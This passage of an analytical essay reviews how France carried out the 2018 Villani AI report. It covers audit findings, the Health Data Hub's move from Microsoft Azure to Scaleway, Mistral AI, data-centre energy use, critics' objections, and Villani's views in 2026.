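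The classification also drew on the national coordinator, who was responsible for carrying out the strategy and had an interest in a good result. Counting recommendations also gives small and large ones equal weight. Public purchasing, for example, accounted for the largest sum in Villani's programme, but the Court found that the state had made very little use of it to spread AI. The "one third" is best read as a rough and possibly generous estimate.

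The Villani report called for a permanent laboratory on work, which would also test retraining. LaborIA, which the labour ministry and Inria set up outside the strategy's budget, partly fills this role by studying how AI affects jobs and skills. In 2025, the Court found no structured plan for retraining on the scale required.

Ecology was not one of the original axes, but phase two still addressed it. The state required environmental assessment in every scheme, and the French standards body, Afnor, wrote a framework for frugal AI, which is designed to use little energy, hardware and data. The framework is on its way to becoming an international standard. About a dozen local authorities are testing frugal AI for their ecological transition. The state committed 18.7 million euros to these tests and had paid 3.3 million by mid-2025.

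The Jean Zay supercomputer's waste heat now warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes, much as Villani hoped data centres would do. Its latest extension multiplied its computing power by 3.4, and each calculation now takes far less energy. But its total electricity use rose by about a quarter, from 19 to about 24 gigawatt-hours a year, and demand for the machine is more than five times what it can supply. This is the rebound effect that Villani warned about, and private data centres worth up to 109 billion euros could repeat it on a much larger scale. In 2025 the Court was still recommending that the state find ways to tell users how much energy their AI consumes, which is close to the comparison website Villani proposed in 2018.

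The digital ethics committee that Villani proposed began work as a national pilot in December 2019, under the bioethics committee he had used as a model, and a decree made it permanent in 2024. The armed forces ministry set up its own ethics committee in January 2020, and that committee has since issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. Villani also wanted public auditors for everyday systems. The nearest equivalent is Inesia, an institute the government launched in 2025 to evaluate AI models and their security. It brings together existing public bodies, and by June 2025 the state had committed none of the 36 million euros intended for it.

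Inclusion is the part of the report least visible in government policy. In 2024 the government chose a few indicators for phase two: the number of people trained in AI, France's research ranking, the money French AI startups raise, and the share of firms using AI. The Villani report had set a target of 40 percent women on digital courses, but none of these indicators counts women, and the Court doesn't assess the target either. The government also uses startup fundraising to judge its work on frugal and trustworthy AI, so a company that raised money for a wasteful model would improve the score.

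Villani's other main idea for inclusion was an AI platform to help people with official paperwork. In 2023 the state's digital directorate tested a similar tool, an AI assistant for advisers at France Services, a network of local offices that offer such help. The trial revealed critical weaknesses in the quality of the answers and in tracing their sources.

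## What do critics object to, and do the objections hold?

The Court of Auditors' figures help show whether the government carried out Villani's plan, but not whether the plan was good. Reviewers attacked it within days of publication, and later events have tested several of their objections.

### Money and markets

The online magazine European Scientist compared France's 1.5 billion euros with the 13 billion that it expected China to invest between 2016 and 2019, and with the 15 billion dollars that the Chinese internet company Alibaba had announced. Olivier Ezratty, a French technology blogger and one of the report's harshest reviewers, thought such comparisons were misleading. He points out in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, on his blog Opinions Libres, that Alibaba's figure was largely a reserve for buying other companies, and that the company planned to recruit only 100 AI researchers.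 He thought France's spending compared well with that of other European governments.

Ezratty's own objection is that French firms lack the large, uniform home market that American and Chinese firms start with, because France is too small and Europe too fragmented. By his count, 113 of the report's 135 proposals concern the use or sale of AI within France. He regards selling to the state, which Villani wanted to encourage, as the most dangerous trap a French startup can fall into.

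Villani wanted France to address the problem of scale by specialising in sectors where it had good data. Ezratty replied that health and transport systems depend heavily on local institutions, so a product that works in French hospitals may not sell abroad. He thought the report neglected generic products, which a company can sell everywhere with few changes. This was his best point, because the language models that took off after 2022 are generic products, and they learned mostly from public text, not from the industrial data that Villani expected the next competition to be about.

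Mistral AI is the best evidence that France could compete anyway. Three researchers who had worked at the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023 to build general-purpose language models. Its success counts against Ezratty's doubt that a French base was big enough and Villani's advice not to take on the American platforms directly. Ezratty also expected foreign laboratories to push up salaries in France but help startups, and he was at least half right.

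Mistral has both French and foreign investors. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, invested 1.3 billion euros in September 2025 for a stake of about 11 percent. Other investors include Bpifrance, several American venture capital funds and Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips Mistral relies on. A French ministry can download one of Mistral's open models and run it on its own computers, and no foreign company can then take the model away. This gives the ministry real independence, although it still depends on foreign chips.

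The rest of the industry is doing worse. In *Politique numérique d'Emmanuel Macron*, a review for the liberal-conservative think tank Institut Thomas More, Dalmont (2025) calls France a "tenant" of its own digital economy. Amazon and Microsoft dominate the cloud market. The state-backed chip factory at Crolles, near Grenoble, is limited to components of 18 to 30 nanometres, while the most advanced chips are at 5 or below. The European Union has 111 "unicorns" (private startups worth at least a billion dollars) compared with 690 in the United States, and the American ones are worth 8.5 times as much in total.

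Dalmont also estimates that more than 70 percent of the 109 billion euros announced in February 2025 comes from outside Europe, from investors such as Canada's Brookfield, the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft and Amazon. His source is an article he wrote the day after the announcement, so the percentage is probably rough. Even if it is right, up to 33 billion euros would come from Europe, about fifteen times what the state had committed to the first two phases of its strategy.

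Villani grants much of this. In *Building a Europe of artificial intelligence*, an abstract for a talk at the Collège de France, he writes that America still leads in AI and that Europe is also behind Asia in many respects. The objection holds for chips and cloud computing, where France can raise far too little money. It is weaker for models, where a good team with a few billion euros has been able to stay competitive.

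### The Health Data Hub

In 2019 the state created the Health Data Hub, a shared platform of the kind Villani had proposed, to pool French health data for research and AI. The state then chose Microsoft's Azure cloud service to host it. Patient groups, senators and the national health insurance fund criticised the choice, according to a parliamentary question by the deputy Philippe Juvin.

According to a presentation of its 2019 criteria, later published by the Health Data Hub (2024), the hub wanted a mature service certified to hold health data, and a contract it could use at once while France worked out its cloud strategy. The presentation also warns that foreign powers were increasingly the first to benefit from innovations France could have led, as with the earliest medical imaging algorithms. The hub therefore chose an American host partly to keep up with foreign competitors. It ran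 no competitive tender because, it said, only Microsoft had the technical capacity. In March 2021 the anti-corruption group Anticor asked the national financial prosecutor to look into favouritism.

American authorities may order an American host to hand over data even if its servers are in Europe. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, the transatlantic data agreement that Villani had called a stopgap. A group of associations, including one for people with haemophilia, then asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the hub's handling of data on the Covid-19 epidemic (*Ordonnance n° 444937*, 2020).

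On 13 October 2020, the judge refused to suspend the Health Data Hub, but this was an urgent procedure with a high bar. Teyssedre's *Commentaire sous CE, ord. réf., 13 octobre 2020* explains that the judge found no "serious and manifestly illegal" breach of privacy or data protection, which is far from approving the arrangement. Hunton's *French Highest Court Rejects Temporary Suspension of France's Health Data Hub* adds that the court recognised a risk of requests from American intelligence services and called for further safeguards under the CNIL's supervision.

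On 8 October, five days before the order, the digital minister Cédric O had already told senators that the government was working on a move to a French or European host. Two and a half years later, the deputy Latombe (2023) asked the health ministry about the move in *Appel d'offres pour nouvel hébergeur du HDH*. His question lapsed in June 2024, when parliament's term ended.

The original deadline for moving the platform was the end of 2022, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. The government missed it and launched a tender only on 1 July 2025, with OVHcloud, Outscale and Scaleway among the French candidates and the move planned for summer 2026. By then it also had a legal duty to act. Guardans (2026) notes in *Are We Ready?* that a law requiring sovereign hosting had been in force since May 2024, but that its implementing decree was still more than a year overdue in February 2026.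 Shortly before, experts had told ministers that they could move the platform in a single step.

On 23 April 2026 the hub, which now uses its French name, chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, as its new host. The Plateforme des données de santé (2026) presents the move as the result of its 2019 strategy of designing the platform so that it could change hosts. The software may have been designed that way, but this does not explain the missed deadline. The selection used more than 350 technical criteria. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* suggests that these criteria mattered more than already holding SecNumCloud, the French state's security certification for cloud services. The move is due in early 2027, according to Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (2026), more than seven years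 after the hub chose Microsoft.

The best defence of the state is that the argument about hosting distracted from what the data could do for patients, a complaint the Court of Auditors has made. There is good evidence for it. The hub's most valuable source was the national health data system, but Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that the system's data were not in the hub because the hub had no sufficiently secure host.

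But the missing data also count against the state's choice of Azure. Hosting the platform on Azure got it running quickly but made it too controversial to receive the data it was meant to share. France accepted the dependence without getting most of the benefit. A European host might have been quicker overall despite a slower start, though nobody can be sure that one was ready in 2019.

The Court also continues to press for sovereignty. In November 2026 it examined the data warehouses that hospitals had built with 75 million euros of public money. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the Court acknowledged progress but regretted that the state did not always require the most sovereign form of hosting. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* interprets the findings to mean that the Court accepts that the national platform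 will no longer be the single point of access to university hospitals' warehouses. If that is correct, the platform has lost part of its purpose just before it gets a French host.

### Two first priorities

The English edition of the Villani report names ecology as AI's first priority in the introduction and human rights in a later passage. Translation may explain some of the inconsistency, since the French wording on ecology is milder. But the problem goes beyond wording, because Villani has no rule for choosing between his aims when they conflict.

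European Scientist pointed out in 2018 that France's aim of catching up with companies that had grown by amassing data conflicted with the GDPR, which the EU was bringing in to restrict how companies use data. Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS, warned at the launch of the strategy that the French should not become specialists in ethics while the Chinese and Americans became specialists in business. The economist Philippe Silberzahn thought the ethics would suffer too, because people can only think properly about a technology by working on it.

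Silberzahn's argument is too strong, because an auditor can detect discrimination on a recruitment site by sending it matched CVs, without having built such a site. Petit's warning is harder to dismiss, given the example of the Health Data Hub. Keeping the national health data off an American cloud protected patients' privacy, but it also kept the data from researchers trying to help patients. The Villani report supports both privacy and research but does not say how much of one to give up for the other.

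Data centres are the largest case. The 1.4-gigawatt AI campus that Bpifrance and its partners are planning would use about 12,300 gigawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full power, roughly 500 times what the Jean Zay supercomputer uses. Macron answers that France's nuclear power stations provide reliable, low-carbon electricity, and he has offered investors 35 sites for new data centres. This is a good answer on carbon emissions, but it does less for Villani's wider aim of frugality, which also covered scarce metals and the rebound effect.

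A data centre that an American company owns and controls uses French electricity without adding much to French independence, so the government would be giving up some of another of its aims for little in return. Jobs and investment may still justify the data centre, but those are not the reasons Villani gave.

Critics object to opposite things. Dalmont criticises European energy policy for favouring restraint when digital industry needs abundant power. Grégory Chatonsky, an artist who works with AI, argues in *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination* that the report moves too easily from making AI greener to using AI to solve the ecological problem in general. Villani's warning about the rebound effect shows that he is more careful than that. But supporters and opponents of a new data centre could both quote his report in their favour.

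A fixed ranking of ecology and independence would probably be worse. France could hardly have built Jean Zay if ecology always came first, and putting independence first would leave no limit on electricity use. Deciding case by case is reasonable provided somebody has to make the decision and justify it, but Villani gave nobody that job. His ethics committee can only advise, and the environmental assessments in phase two estimate a scheme's environmental impact without setting a limit.

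### Culture and imagination

Chatonsky makes a more basic complaint: the report's title promises to give AI a meaning, and he asks what can do that if not culture. He sees an industrial plan that defines France by its economy. The report notes that science fiction influences AI but draws no practical conclusion, and it has no policy for the arts. He observes that French public works traditionally set aside 1 percent of their budget for art, and that the AI plan had no equivalent.

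Part of this objection depends on how one reads the word *sens*. Villani mainly uses it to mean a direction, set by public needs such as health and ecology, which are not simply economic. Chatonsky's list of the favoured sectors even omits the environment. Villani also included short stories by two writers in the French edition, though a reader could fairly call them decoration.

Chatonsky's view of technology has held up better than his reading of the report. He argued that AI draws on literature, art and images as well as science, and that American companies saw innovation as a matter of desire rather than usefulness. The products that made AI popular a few years later produced text and pictures, and people took to them before it was clear what they were for. The French planners had focused on sectors and challenges instead.

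Chatonsky does not claim that an arts budget would have produced a French ChatGPT, nor does his objection imply it. Leaving out culture matters more in practice for copyright. Villani treated text and data mining as a question of whether researchers should need publishers' permission. Writers and illustrators have a larger stake in this mining now that companies use their work to train systems that can imitate them.

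### Existential risk

Ezratty calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, the elephant in the room. The Villani report does not discuss research towards it, even though DeepMind was working on it and was about to open a laboratory in Paris. Ezratty's complaint was as much about France's lack of scientific ambition as about ethics. People who worry about existential risk would add that humans might lose control of such a system, and that a government should prepare before it knows whether anyone can build one.

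Villani set these threats aside as speculative because he wanted to focus attention on systems already in use. This was a fair choice in 2018, when programs were influencing decisions about prisoners and job applicants, anyone could investigate their errors, and few officials had time to study them.

But his reason depends on which systems are in use. In Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, a joint interview from July 2026, the mathematician Loucas Pillaud-Vivien describes "agentic" AI that can operate a computer, modify files and run other software, and he expects it to be the next kind to reach the general public. Following Villani's advice to look at current systems now means asking how people keep control of them.

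Villani still resists part of this, insisting in the same interview that a program is only a formula and does not think, want or seek anything. He may be right, but a program with access to a company's files can do a great deal of damage by carrying out a badly chosen instruction, whether or not it wants anything.

In 2025 the French state launched Inesia, an evaluation institute that brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. Its work resembles the outside audits Villani proposed for everyday algorithms, but goes further than the report by also covering the most capable models. Its budget was still uncommitted in mid-2025.

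France also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call therefore does little to constrain anyone. But it shows that France now treats the safety of advanced AI as a matter for governments, which makes Villani's omission look more serious than it did in 2018.

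### Villani in 2026

Villani told Regards that his working definition of AI in 2018 was any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought only humans could do. He now adds, seriously, that it has to attract "buzz", because what counts as AI keeps changing with public attention. He concludes that AI is a political and social object as well as a scientific one. The Villani report started from much the same idea.

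He has become more doubtful about AI's economic rewards. He says AI has transformed programming, but it isn't clear that companies save time once they have tested and corrected the results. He also describes a possible arms race in which everyone has the same tools and spends more just to keep up, as in cybersecurity, where AI helps both attackers and defenders. This complicates his case for national investment, because France might have to keep spending to avoid falling behind without becoming much richer or more independent.

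In 2018 Villani hoped machines would take over routine tasks at work and leave people the creative ones. He now fears that AI could take away the pleasure of understanding, and says a civilisation that automated even the joy of thinking would be strange.

Villani once believed that politicians mainly needed better scientific information to make good decisions, but he now puts courage first, according to *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*, an October 2026 programme page from the broadcaster Public Sénat. His report aimed to supply information and drew on interviews with hundreds of people. Ministers knew about proposals such as using public purchasing but did little with them, which gives some support to his new view.

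On the same programme, Villani admitted that scientists had been naive about AI and warned that it could "replace" mathematicians, according to *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd'hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026). In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had already denounced the way AI was being used to "solve" mathematical problems as parasitic and damaging to science, according to *L'IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (Manach, 2026). Villani's admission was about the scientific world, not his report. But the report had expected a shortage of researchers and warned that Google and Facebook could hire them all.
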